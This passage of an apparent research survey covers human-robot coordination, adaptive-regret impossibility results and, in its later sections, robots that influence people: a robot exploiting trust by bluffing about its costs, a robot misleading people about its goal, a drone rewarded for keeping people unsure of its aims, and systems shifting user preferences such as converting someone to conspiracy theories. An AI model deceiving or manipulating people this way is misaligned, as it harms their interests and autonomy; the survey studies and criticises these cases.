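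Only 21 per cent of the episodes in which the agent switched succeeded. The agent picked the right ingredient first in 87 per cent of episodes, and nearly all of its successes began this way. An agent that guessed among the three types of partner in the first episode and knew the answer in the other four would be right (1/3 + 4)/5 of the time, which is also 87 per cent. Memory of earlier episodes may therefore matter more than probing within an episode.

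Biswas and colleagues compare these behaviours with those in van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), *Becoming Team Members*. In that experiment, 24 people worked with a virtual robot to free an earthquake victim from rubble while the robot learned from the results. Van Zoelen and colleagues identified 23 patterns of interaction, including waiting for a team member to start, following a team member's action, and signalling by trying out actions. Biswas and colleagues also attribute taking initiative to this research, but the list has no pattern by that name. People also concentrated on their own task, left most of the work to the robot or tried to limit the damage it caused, so a partner that waits and then follows represents only some of what people do.

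### Does leading require a model of the partner?

In the three-recipe kitchen, NestRL may not do better than a fixed policy. Level-1 partners learned to follow cooks who make the same dish whatever happens, so a cook with a fixed policy should suit them very well. Biswas and colleagues did not compare NestRL with a fixed policy, but their other experiment suggests how one would perform.

In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must choose the same fruit out of three, stand next to it and pick it together. NestRL succeeded 86 per cent of the time with unseen level-1 partners, compared with 38 to 58 per cent for agents that had trained with fixed partners. But level-1 agents succeeded 93 to 95 per cent of the time with the fixed specialists they had trained with, each of which always walks to the same kind of fruit. The test partners had trained with the same specialists, so a specialist would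 probably have done better with them than NestRL did.

The six-recipe kitchen provides better evidence that the agent adapts to its partner. A fixed cook could succeed there with at most a third of the partners, while NestRL succeeded 77 per cent of the time. The other architectures succeeded 28 to 41 per cent of the time, but they were trained with fixed cooks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training partners from that of the architecture.

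### Tests with people

Twenty-five people played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE in the three-recipe kitchen. Teams delivered 79.6 per cent of their salads with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). Performance improved over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed about the same with PACE. People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 out of 7, against 2.56 for PACE).

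Both delivery rates are close to the 82 and 56 per cent seen in simulation, which suggests the level-1 partners were a reasonable substitute for these participants. However, the preparation may have made the participants behave like level-1 partners. Before the test, each played eleven episodes with rule-based cooks, and the instructions warned that the AI partner might prefer different recipes. The participants had therefore practised with much the same kind of partner as the level-1 agents had, which would help an agent that leads.

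PACE was apparently originally trained with fixed cooks, so the study also can't show how much of the difference came from the practice partners. Testing one architecture with both kinds of training would answer that, and adding a fixed cook to the comparison would show whether people needed an adaptive partner at all.

An agent can learn to work with people who adapt without practising with adaptive partners. In *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, Li, Ni and colleagues used a game in which one spaceship draws a fortress's fire while the other shoots it. Their agent tracked the person's behaviour by comparing recent play with a library of fixed policies, then switched to the best partner for the closest match. It performed 42.3 per cent better than an agent that switched at random. The people's own adaptation also contributed to the teams' performance.

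### Partners with limited repertoires

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trained agents level by level before NestRL did, using the card game Hanabi. ConventionPlay, the method of Sriraman and colleagues, adds partners that can adapt to some conventions and not others. It starts with agents that each follow one convention and groups them by how well they play together. It then trains level-1 partners on different subsets of the groups. The final agent practises with both the fixed and the adaptive partners, so it has to find out whether its current partner can adapt.

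This matters most when some conventions score more points than others. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner starts with a convention worth 1 point per round when a better one is worth 2. Probing, or trying to move the partner to the better convention, takes three rounds in which nobody scores. Accepting the partner's convention yields 20 points, while probing yields 34 if the partner switches and 17 if not. Probing is worthwhile if the chance of a switch is above 3/17, or about 18 per cent. With six rounds left, probing yields at most 6 points, the same as accepting the partner's convention.

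In such a game, the ConventionPlay agent probed for three to six rounds when its partner would never change, whereas most other methods adopted the partner's convention within three. The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* addresses one objection to NestRL's test, because some of its adaptive partners are programs written by hand, independently of the training. The table shows normalised returns when every convention has a different value, using the version of ConventionPlay that groups agents by spectral clustering.

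| Task | Test partners | Best other method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| | Trained to adapt | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| | Hand-written, adaptive | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| | Trained to adapt | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| | Hand-written, adaptive | 27.9 | 36.6 |
| Building an object with tools | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| | Trained to adapt | 14.5 | 53.7 |
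| | Hand-written, adaptive | 24.8 | 58.6 |

The method's advantage with hand-written partners was small in the matching game but substantial in the other two tasks. In the building task, the other methods often deadlocked, with each agent waiting for the other to commit, as two level-1 cooks might. The hand-written partners still fit the method's basic assumption, since each has a fixed set of behaviors and follows a competent lead within that set. None of the tests involved people.

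Leading can also go wrong when both agents try to lead. In the earlier version, two copies of ConventionPlay reached 60 per cent of the achievable return in the matching game with unequal payoffs, while two copies of a rival method reached 92 per cent. In the landmark task, the two methods were about equal (65 and 64 per cent). No learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner, and both ConventionPlay and NestRL rely on partners who will often follow.

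### Coordination without adaptive practice partners

Recent language models offer another way to avoid private conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running programs) two hours to write a policy for a cooperative game. They told the agents to make the policy work with independently written partners, but the agents could test it only by having it play with copies of itself.

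In an Overcooked kitchen where partners have to form a convention during play, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 145 in self-play and −81 in cross-play. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 in self-play and 172 in cross-play. Policies written by different models also worked together. The models may coordinate partly because they learned similar things from their training data, although GPT-6 Astra did well without being able to name any of the benchmark's six kitchens. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its policies against.

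A designer can also tell the agent which convention to use. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a written guide to the hints that human Hanabi players use, its score when playing with a program that follows those hints rose from 14.87 to 20.25. The program scores 21.05 when playing with a copy of itself.

Biswas and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-6.1, in their kitchens, giving it ready-made skills such as "chop" so that it didn't have to control each movement. Without any practice, it succeeded with 89 per cent of the salads in the three-recipe kitchen, where it could choose a dish and let its partner follow. NestRL succeeded with 82 per cent. In the six-recipe kitchen, where many partners couldn't make the dish it chose, GPT-6.1 succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for NestRL. Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent in the first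 episode with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it was learning what each partner could do, but too slowly to catch up within a round.

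## Why no learner can cooperate with every adaptive partner

Every method described so far assumes something about how partners change, and a better algorithm would have to as well. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that for any learning algorithm, there is an adaptive partner with whom it does worse in the long run than if it had repeated one fixed action. This holds even when the only partners considered are those who forgive every early mistake.

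The setting is a matrix game repeated forever. In each round, the robot and the partner choose actions at the same time, and a table gives the payoff. The robot knows the table but not the partner's strategy, which is a rule for the whole series of rounds and so includes any learning the partner does.

### Regret when the partner reacts

Loftin and Oliehoek compare the robot with a list of alternatives called experts. In their proof, each expert simply repeats one action. The robot's adaptive regret is

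max over experts e of V(e, partner) − V(robot, partner)

where V is the long-run average payoff per encounter. V(e, partner) is what the expert would have earned from the first encounter on, with the partner reacting to the expert instead of the robot. The older measure, external regret, assumes that the partner would have acted the same whatever the robot did:

max over experts e of the average of G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)

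where G is the payoff and aₙ and bₙ are the actions that the robot and the partner actually took in encounter n.

In the constructed driver example, the car that always brakes hard has zero external regret in the long run, for the same reason that it has zero tracking regret. But it would have earned 6 per encounter instead of 1 if it had always braked gently, so its adaptive regret is 5 per encounter.

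Players who cooperate successfully can have higher external regret than players who defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), two players who both minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each. Two players who use tit-for-tat get 0.6 each, but their external regret keeps growing because each could have earned more by defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless.

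### Two partners who can't both be satisfied

Loftin and Oliehoek begin with a small game in which the robot has two actions and the partner has three. The table shows the robot's payoff.

| | b¹ | b² | b³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a¹ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a² | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays b¹ as long as the robot plays a¹, but switches to b³ forever if the robot ever plays a². Another plays b² until the robot plays a¹, then switches to b³ forever. With either partner, the robot could earn 2 per encounter by repeating the right action from the start. But it has to make its first move before it has seen anything, and whichever action it picks would make one of the two partners switch to b³ forever.

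If the robot picks a¹ with probability p and then sticks to its choice, it averages 1 + p with the first partner and 2 − p with the second. It can guarantee at most 3/2, by setting p = ½, so its adaptive regret is ½.

Few people would punish a partner forever for one move. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a milder version, in which someone switches to a safe but second-best action when a partner doesn't behave as expected. For example, a warehouse worker might always walk the long way round a robot after one near miss. Action b³ is safe because its payoff is 1 whatever the robot does.

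### Partners who forgive quickly and partners who forgive eventually

A learner can do much better if the effects of its early mistakes fade within a known time. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if there are constants c and r > ¼, and a number μₑ for each expert e, such that after any history, following expert e for s encounters gives an average payoff within c·s⁻ʳ of μₑ in expectation. If c = 1 and r = ½, 100 encounters are enough to estimate μₑ to within 0.1 in expectation, however long the learner and its partner have already worked together. The existing strategic experts algorithm of Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo guarantees no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

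A partner who learns by fictitious play isn't flexible. Suppose such a partner shares the payoffs in the table and the robot has played a¹ 100 times. If the robot now tries a², the partner keeps expecting a¹ and playing b¹, so the robot earns 0 for about 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds of a¹, it would earn 0 for about 1,000. A trial of any preset length will therefore mislead the robot if it has already played a¹ for long enough.

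This partner does eventually adjust, though, and from then on a² earns 2 every time. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if each expert's long-run average is the same after every history. Every flexible partner is open-ended, but an open-ended partner can take any amount of time to adjust. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play is open-ended towards fixed actions in every fully cooperative game. The version of fictitious play that counts only the last ten encounters is also flexible.

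### The theorem and how the proof works

The main theorem covers games with payoffs between 0 and 1. For any N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions for each player in which, whatever algorithm the robot uses, some open-ended partner leaves it with an adaptive regret of at least

½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N. As δ approaches 0, the bound approaches 0.056 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. It approaches ½ as N grows.

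In the proof's game, the reward is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The partner starts by choosing at random, so the robot's average reward is 1/N whatever it does. What the partner does next depends on the robot's algorithm.

Suppose first that the algorithm always settles on one action for good. Anyone who knows the algorithm can choose a time by which it will almost certainly have settled, and can find the action it is least likely to settle on. The partner plays at random until that time. After that, the partner matches the robot only if the robot's last action was the unlikely one, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The robot has usually settled on a different action, so it earns an average of 1/N forever when it could have earned 1. With ten actions, its regret is close to 0.8 or higher.

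Now suppose the algorithm never stops exploring. The partner predicts how long the robot will stay with its current action, plays at random until that time has passed, and only then starts to match. The robot nearly always switches too soon. After each switch, the partner waits longer relative to its prediction, halving the chance that the robot will outlast it next time. The chance that the robot ever outlasts the partner therefore stays below δ. A robot that learned nothing and always played the same action would have coordinated perfectly with this partner in the long run, earning 1. With ten actions, the learning robot's regret is therefore close to 0.9.

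An algorithm can also settle with some probability and otherwise explore forever. The first partner does more damage if the algorithm usually settles, and the second does more if it usually keeps exploring. The general bound comes from the settling probability at which both partners do equal damage.

Loftin and Oliehoek also try a more lenient measure, which compares the robot with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible start. This doesn't help, because the partners in the proof already let the robot recover from any early mistake. The robot fails because it never learns in time how they would have responded to different behavior.

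### What the theorem means for human partners

Loftin and Oliehoek design each partner to defeat one particular algorithm, but nobody selects a robot's users to defeat its algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a robot that works well with most people, and RILI's bound for partners from one distribution is a weaker guarantee of this kind. The partner in the proof also has no goal. If it shared the robot's payoff, its random play would hurt both of them.

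The argument also has a technical gap, because the partner's strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out when an algorithm may either settle or explore forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could cooperate with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

The theorem concerns infinite play, so it also has little bearing on a robot that will work with someone for a month. A guarantee of zero adaptive regret would be just as uninformative, because a person who needed 1,000 encounters to adjust would count as open-ended, and no finite number of failures affects a long-run average.

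The second half of the proof does describe a mistake that real robots could make, which is to evaluate each policy before the partner has adjusted to it. If people need two weeks to adjust to a robot and its manufacturer changes its behaviour every week, the manufacturer will always be measuring reactions that are partly to earlier behaviour. The third machine in the cursor game avoided this problem because people adjusted within its 20-second trials.

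People might also take longer to adjust after each change if they stop expecting the robot's new behaviour to last. They would then resemble the partner in the proof, at least for a while. Researchers could test this by giving people the same final version of a robot after either few or many earlier changes, and measuring how long they take to adjust to it.

### Requiring partners to adapt for a reason

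Loftin and Oliehoek propose to avoid this problem by considering only partners whose adaptation is rational with respect to a shared goal. They sketch two versions. In computational rationality, the partner uses the simplest of the strategies that do best given its beliefs about the robot. A partner who is sure that the robot will always play a¹ has no reason to adopt the unforgiving strategy, since "always play b¹" earns the same and is simpler. In a cognitive hierarchy, partners reason at levels like those in NestRL, up to a fixed limit. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding algorithms with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

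Assuming that the partner is rational may rule out fewer behaviors than it seems to. In the small game, a partner who shares the robot's payoff and believes it will play a¹ with probability p expects a payoff of 2p from b¹ and 2(1 − p) from b². The larger of these is always at least 1, so b³, which always gives 1, never has a higher expected payoff than both. But a cautious person who no longer trusts the robot may well prefer b³ because its payoff is certain.

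In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) assume instead that each partner keeps its external regret low against anyone, and that any two members of the population do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. A stranger can still fail with such a population because its members may recognise each other by a private handshake. If the handshake consists of three moves with three options each, a stranger who guesses has a 1 in 27 chance of getting it right.

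The robot therefore needs recordings of members playing with each other. It copies their opening moves until it learns what its partner wants, then commits to a strategy. The partner's best response to that strategy leaves the partner about as well off as before, and the low-regret assumption ensures that the partner adjusts to it. The robot needs far less data because it imitates only the opening. With two actions each, there are 64 possible histories after three rounds and more than a trillion after 20. But the recordings must also include the preferences of everyone in them, which would be hard to obtain from people.

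Liu and colleagues respond most directly to the theorem, proving that low regret is impossible unless the partner's memory is imperfect. Limiting memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because a partner can use its own actions to record what happened earlier. The unforgiving partner, for example, needs to remember only one round, since it plays b³ whenever it played b³ in the previous round.

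Liu and colleagues therefore require memory to fade. Given the last L rounds, earlier rounds may multiply an action's probability by no less than 1 − dᴸ⁺¹, where d is below 1. If d = ½, everything before the last nine rounds can lower an action's probability by at most about 0.1 per cent.

The guarantee for one of their algorithms, which minimises a simplified form of regret, requires d to be at most ⅛ in a two-player game. Past play as a whole can then change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7, so the guarantee covers only partners who hardly react. For example, a driver who passes 10 per cent of the time after gentle braking could pass no more than 11.4 per cent of the time after hard braking.

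Another of their algorithms allows the partner to react more strongly, but the partner must have a fixed memory length, give every action some probability and change its rule slowly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise assumes that the other agent's response depends only on the learner's last m policies, so using one policy for m episodes is enough to reveal the response to it.

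These are plausible assumptions about some people. A robot's designer could check them by measuring how long a change in the robot's behaviour keeps affecting the person.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Even a well-meaning, rational partner can be hard to predict if the partner is also trying to predict the robot. The robot then has to model the partner's model of the robot, which contains a model of the partner, and so on. *Game Theory of Mind* (2008) describes this as an infinite regress.

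Rational learning is the classic attempt to handle adaptive partners. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who each start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies the other might be using, then update it by Bayes' rule and play a best response to it. If each prior gives any positive probability to the other player's actual strategy, the players' predictions become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It allows for partners who learn, because a strategy includes the way they learn.

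But the condition is circular. The robot's prior must include the partner's strategy, which depends on the partner's prior about the robot. The partner's prior must include the robot's strategy, which depends on the robot's prior.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate the problem with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability. Each then shows whichever side seems more likely to win, without randomizing, and switches when the evidence changes. Neither is using a fixed probability, so each player's prior excludes the other's actual strategy.

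Adding the missing strategy to one player's prior doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The wider prior changes that player's best response, and the other player's prior may not include the new response. Widening the other player's prior then changes that player's best response, and so on. Both priors have to be rich enough from the start to include the best responses they lead to.

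Foster and Young prove a stronger result for games of this kind. If the players don't know each other's exact payoffs, then with probability one at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. The result applies to perfectly rational players, and Foster and Young's example depends on the players having opposed interests, because a predictable player loses.

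A robot that shares a goal with its partner usually gains by being predictable. In simulations reported in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014), agents playing hide-and-seek were bad at predicting more sophisticated opponents. But in a coordination game where each agent preferred a different meeting point, they predicted more sophisticated partners well and even benefited from those partners' sophistication.

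Idealised agents can avoid this circularity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal solution to the grain of truth problem, and Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses limit-computable priors, which a program can approximate better and better, though there may be no way to tell when it has reached the right answer. A robot therefore can't rely on such a calculation to finish before it has to act.

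### Stopping at a fixed level

A practical robot has to stop the regress somewhere, as NestRL does at level 2. How much stopping hurts performance depends on the game. In the cursor game, the person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15 and the machine's is m = h. A person who expects m = 0 chooses −0.133. A machine that expects this also chooses −0.133, and a person who expects that chooses −0.178. One more round of reasoning gives −0.193. The choices approach the Nash equilibrium at −0.2, so after the first few steps, further reasoning changes them little. In matching pennies, the choices cycle forever, and stopping one step later can reverse the choice.

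People seem to reason only a few steps ahead about others. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) cites findings from behavioural game theory of one to three steps. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked participants for whole strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and for their beliefs about other people's strategies, and classified a substantial fraction of participants as level 1 or level 2.

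Participants with more experience tended to reason at a higher level, so a person's level may rise while they work with a robot. The level also varies with the task. According to *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), people reach level 3 or 4 in a simple number game but sometimes struggle with level 2 when the payoffs are more complicated.

Deeper reasoning also requires more computation. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) gives the number of planning problems as the number of possible models raised to the power of the reasoning level. With ten models, that is 100 problems at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. In the paper's simulated market, a level-2 seller became so sceptical that a level-3 agent had little opportunity to deceive it.

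These are good reasons for a robot to stop at level 2 or 3, but they don't show that people's behaviour fits a hierarchy of levels. The levels have to start from some level-0 behaviour, and if the designer gets that wrong, the error carries into every level above it.

People also coordinate through conventions they already know. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* measured categories of convention, and in 16 of them people scored above trained agents at all five levels of reasoning. The paper suggests that communities may have developed such rules over years and then taught them. A robot would probably learn these conventions faster by watching people use them than by reasoning one level deeper.

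## Who benefits when a robot influences a person

Sagheb and colleagues define a robot as influencing a person when the person behaves differently than they otherwise would and the robot earns more reward. This definition doesn't require the person to be better off. In their driving studies, the autonomous car lost reward as the driver went faster, while the score on the driver's screen rose with speed. Both lost points in a crash, but otherwise the car gained what the driver lost. A car that kept its influence for 30 encounters therefore held down its drivers' progress. Some drivers may still have benefited overall at the intersection, because they lost 100 points in a crash and this car had fewer crashes there than the other two.

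Whether a person benefits from a robot's influence depends on what the robot changes. It can change how well they do a task, what they believe about the robot, which of several workable conventions they follow, or what they want.

### Skill

A person's skill should be measured by how well they later perform, without help, at something they wanted to do better. Asking people whether they have improved is not enough. When a robot arm taught people to steer it, they gave better commands but did not report any improvement.

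*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) used a test of this kind. People demonstrated a task for a robot to copy, and one group practised with augmented-reality guidance. The researchers then removed the guidance and retrained the robot on new demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 14 to 75 per cent with the guided group and fell from 17 to 15 per cent with the control group. With a different object, it rose from 22 to 91 per cent with the guided group and from 22 to 25 per cent with the control group. The robot's success rate measures the person's skill in this test, because the robot improved only when its teacher did. Whether the teachers benefited depends on whether they wanted to be good at teaching robots.

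### Beliefs about the robot

We can judge a change in a person's belief by whether the new belief is true and whether it increases the person's own reward. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a game in which a robot fails both tests. A robot and a person set a table over two turns, and each can bring up to two plates per turn, though not both at once. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates subtracts 0.2u² from the robot's score and 0.25u² from the person's, but the person doesn't know the robot's penalty.

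A second plate earns one more point but adds three times the effort penalty of the first. An honest robot would therefore bring two plates whenever its penalty for the first was below a third of a point. If it brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and takes over.

| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts as if the person knew its costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
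| Robot exploits trust | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table is missing a plate. A person who allows for bluffing can avoid this only if they are already fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot. If they think every level of difficulty between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely, the bluff still works.

A robot that exploits a person's trust doesn't always hurt them. In a simulation where a robot and a person push a table, the robot first pulled the table away from the goal to convince the person that it disliked effort. The person then pushed harder, and both did better on their objectives. The robot did dislike effort, with a true weight on effort that averaged 5, while the simulated person's first guess averaged 0.1. At least at the start, pulling the table therefore moved the person's belief towards the truth, which may be why both gained.

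Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a pendulum on a screen with a robot's help. Both aimed to keep the pendulum upright, but the robot also aimed to have the person do more of the work. In one condition, the robot began by knocking the pendulum off balance. People then spent more of the time controlling the pendulum (p < 0.001), and it stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). The robot also misled people about its goal. They rated the statement that it wanted to keep the pendulum upright at 3.45 out of 7, against 5.60 for the ordinary robot, yet felt they understood both robots about equally well.

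Losey and Sadigh suggest that this could help in rehabilitation, where patients may let a machine do too much. A patient might well agree to it. But the study measured effort, not recovery or learning, so it can't show that the extra work benefited anyone.

### Conventions

When several conventions work, we can fairly judge a robot's influence by whether the person would choose the new convention if they knew what the robot knows. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to change how people play Overcooked. The agents learned only from recordings of people playing with each other, using an algorithm that assigns lower value to actions absent from the recordings.

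The first agent learned from 20 recordings of ordinary play and 5 in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters. It then had to play under a new rule, such as double points when its partner delivered the soup. It learned to leave a plate near its partner, who picked it up and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had passed a plate this way. Some players had put plates down and others had picked up nearby plates, and the algorithm combined the two behaviors. Ten people tested the agents, with 30 games for each method in each kitchen. The first agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and one trained in simulation.

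A second agent estimated its partner's latent strategy from the last few steps, so it could respond to changes within a game. When tomato soup was worth double, it blocked the way to the onions, but only while its partner was heading there. It outscored a version of LILI that had learned from the same recordings. When paired with a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because no team can deliver anything until its first soup has cooked.

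Hong and colleagues describe the people as "suboptimal", but this depends on the scoring rule. The agent's rule favored tomatoes, while the experiment's premise is that its partner was playing by the standard rule, under which onions are just as good. Fetching onions was not a mistake by that standard rule. People gained from switching to tomatoes only if they also cared about the agent's score, and in that case telling them about the tomatoes might have worked as well as blocking their way.

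### Preferences

Changes in a person's preferences are harder to judge than changes in skill, because people use their preferences to decide whether a change is good. Someone who becomes a better driver can assess the change by what they already wanted. If a robot changes what they want, they may judge whether it was an improvement differently than they would have before.

An influencing robot's objective includes V(zᵢ₊₁), the value of later encounters. If the robot's reward depends on what people want, as when it is trained on their approval, and z includes the person's wants, then V is higher for wants that are easy to satisfy. The robot can then increase its reward either by serving the person better or by giving them wants that it can serve more easily, and its objective does not distinguish between the two.

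*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a system's influence on a person with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Besides the state s, the process includes a variable θ, which covers everything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both s and θ, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

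In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now values this at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that Bob's current self judges each step. Over H steps, showing him the material every time earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive for any H above 2. Over ten steps it earns 800, although Bob at the start wanted none of it.

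Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible values of θ and can't return from the second to the first. If the second value gives a higher long-run average reward than the system could get without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait, for example, brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it.

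The mathematics also can't tell good influence from bad. Replace the conspiracy theories with exercises that a patient hates at first and later values, and the numbers could stay the same. Most people would approve of the second case, so the choice of objective needs a judgement from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
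|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if H is above 2 |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't aim for anything better than that, and may still cause unwanted change |
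| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no departure from their natural course | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

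Optimizing the initial objective can even push people away from their starting preferences. Suppose Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that counts only his original wish will keep him writing poetry, even though he would later value every step of it at −10.

A robot also has trouble telling which of these things has changed. A driver who starts giving way may care more about safety or may just expect the car to be assertive. Mun and colleagues model both possibilities and acknowledge that a driver's actions alone can't show which is true. They had to use their own assumptions about drivers to produce the values they checked their estimates against.

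### Planning for influence

Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots will inevitably influence people. Drivers may become more defensive around a car that always merges aggressively, or learn to push past one that always yields. Designers cause these effects even if they ignore them. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that leaving preference change out of a model does not prevent it. They also argue that avoiding unwanted influence is harder than influencing people on purpose, and so requires a better model.

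Other work starts from what people are entitled to. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) distinguishes supportive influence from manipulation, which disregards users' interests or goes against them. Manipulation can begin at the design stage, when goals such as engagement or compliance become part of a robot's objective, and the risk is greatest in long-term interaction. By this standard, the cars in the driving studies would need scrutiny before being used around people, because avoiding a crash was the only one of the driver's goals included in their reward.

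These positions are partly compatible. If influence is unavoidable, designers should predict it, but that doesn't mean they should reward the robot for it. They could use the strategy dynamics f to forecast how each policy would affect people and reject the harmful ones, while leaving V(zᵢ₊₁) out of the robot's objective. But a car whose objective omits later encounters will brake hard every time, as in the constructed driver example. Planning for influence can also benefit people. In the cursor game, even the machine that steered people to its own optimum left them better off, in theory, than the Nash equilibrium would have.

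Hong and colleagues write that influence helps when the agent knows more than the person and does harm when the agent has the wrong objective. They recommend giving agents a proper estimate of their own uncertainty. There is little evidence about the effects of influence over months, and the driving studies by Sagheb and colleagues and by Mun and colleagues report no follow-up.

### Telling the person

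The best evidence on disclosure comes from chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, in line with the European Union's new rule that users must know when they are dealing with AI. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

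Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because at least 98 per cent of each group knew they had talked with an AI anyway. Marking a car "autonomous" might have as little effect. A useful notice would state what the car is trying to get drivers to do.

Even then, half the effect remained, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices. Daily contact with the same robot would soon show whether they do. Disclosure also conflicts with some methods of keeping influence. Sagheb and colleagues gave their drone a bonus for keeping people unsure of its aims, and drivers gave Mun and colleagues' adaptive car a median of 4 out of 7 for how well they could anticipate it, compared with 6 for the version that sought only trust. An honest explanation could remove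 much of these robots' influence. It would also end the bluff in the plate game, because the robot brings all four plates if the person knows its costs. A robot that teaches people to steer it should lose much less influence by explaining itself.

Consent requires more than disclosure. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, 2025) applies the legal principles of informed consent to robots that smile or hesitate as people do. These cues can trigger social instincts as if the robot were a person, so it is doubtful that users can be properly informed about their effect. On a public road, most of the people a car influences are not its users and have had no chance to consent.

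### Limiting or penalising change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where a baseline policy would have led them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a related approach on simulated users, using a penalty instead of limits. The penalty compares how much users value the items they choose with how much they would value those items if their preferences had changed only in ways the designer considers safe. An item worth 5 to the user now, but 2 under the safe preferences, adds 3 to the penalty.

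By this measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse than a short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. The last comparison is biased in the penalty's favour, because the recommender with the penalty was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. The researchers also acknowledge that the method penalises harmless changes that the designer didn't list as safe.

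A robot would need a different baseline from the one in the recommender study, which used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. A car that drove at random would be dangerous, and a parked car would still affect traffic. Limiting changes in behaviour would also penalise learning, unless the designer could separate changes in preferences from changes in skills and beliefs.

### Rewarding the person's own results

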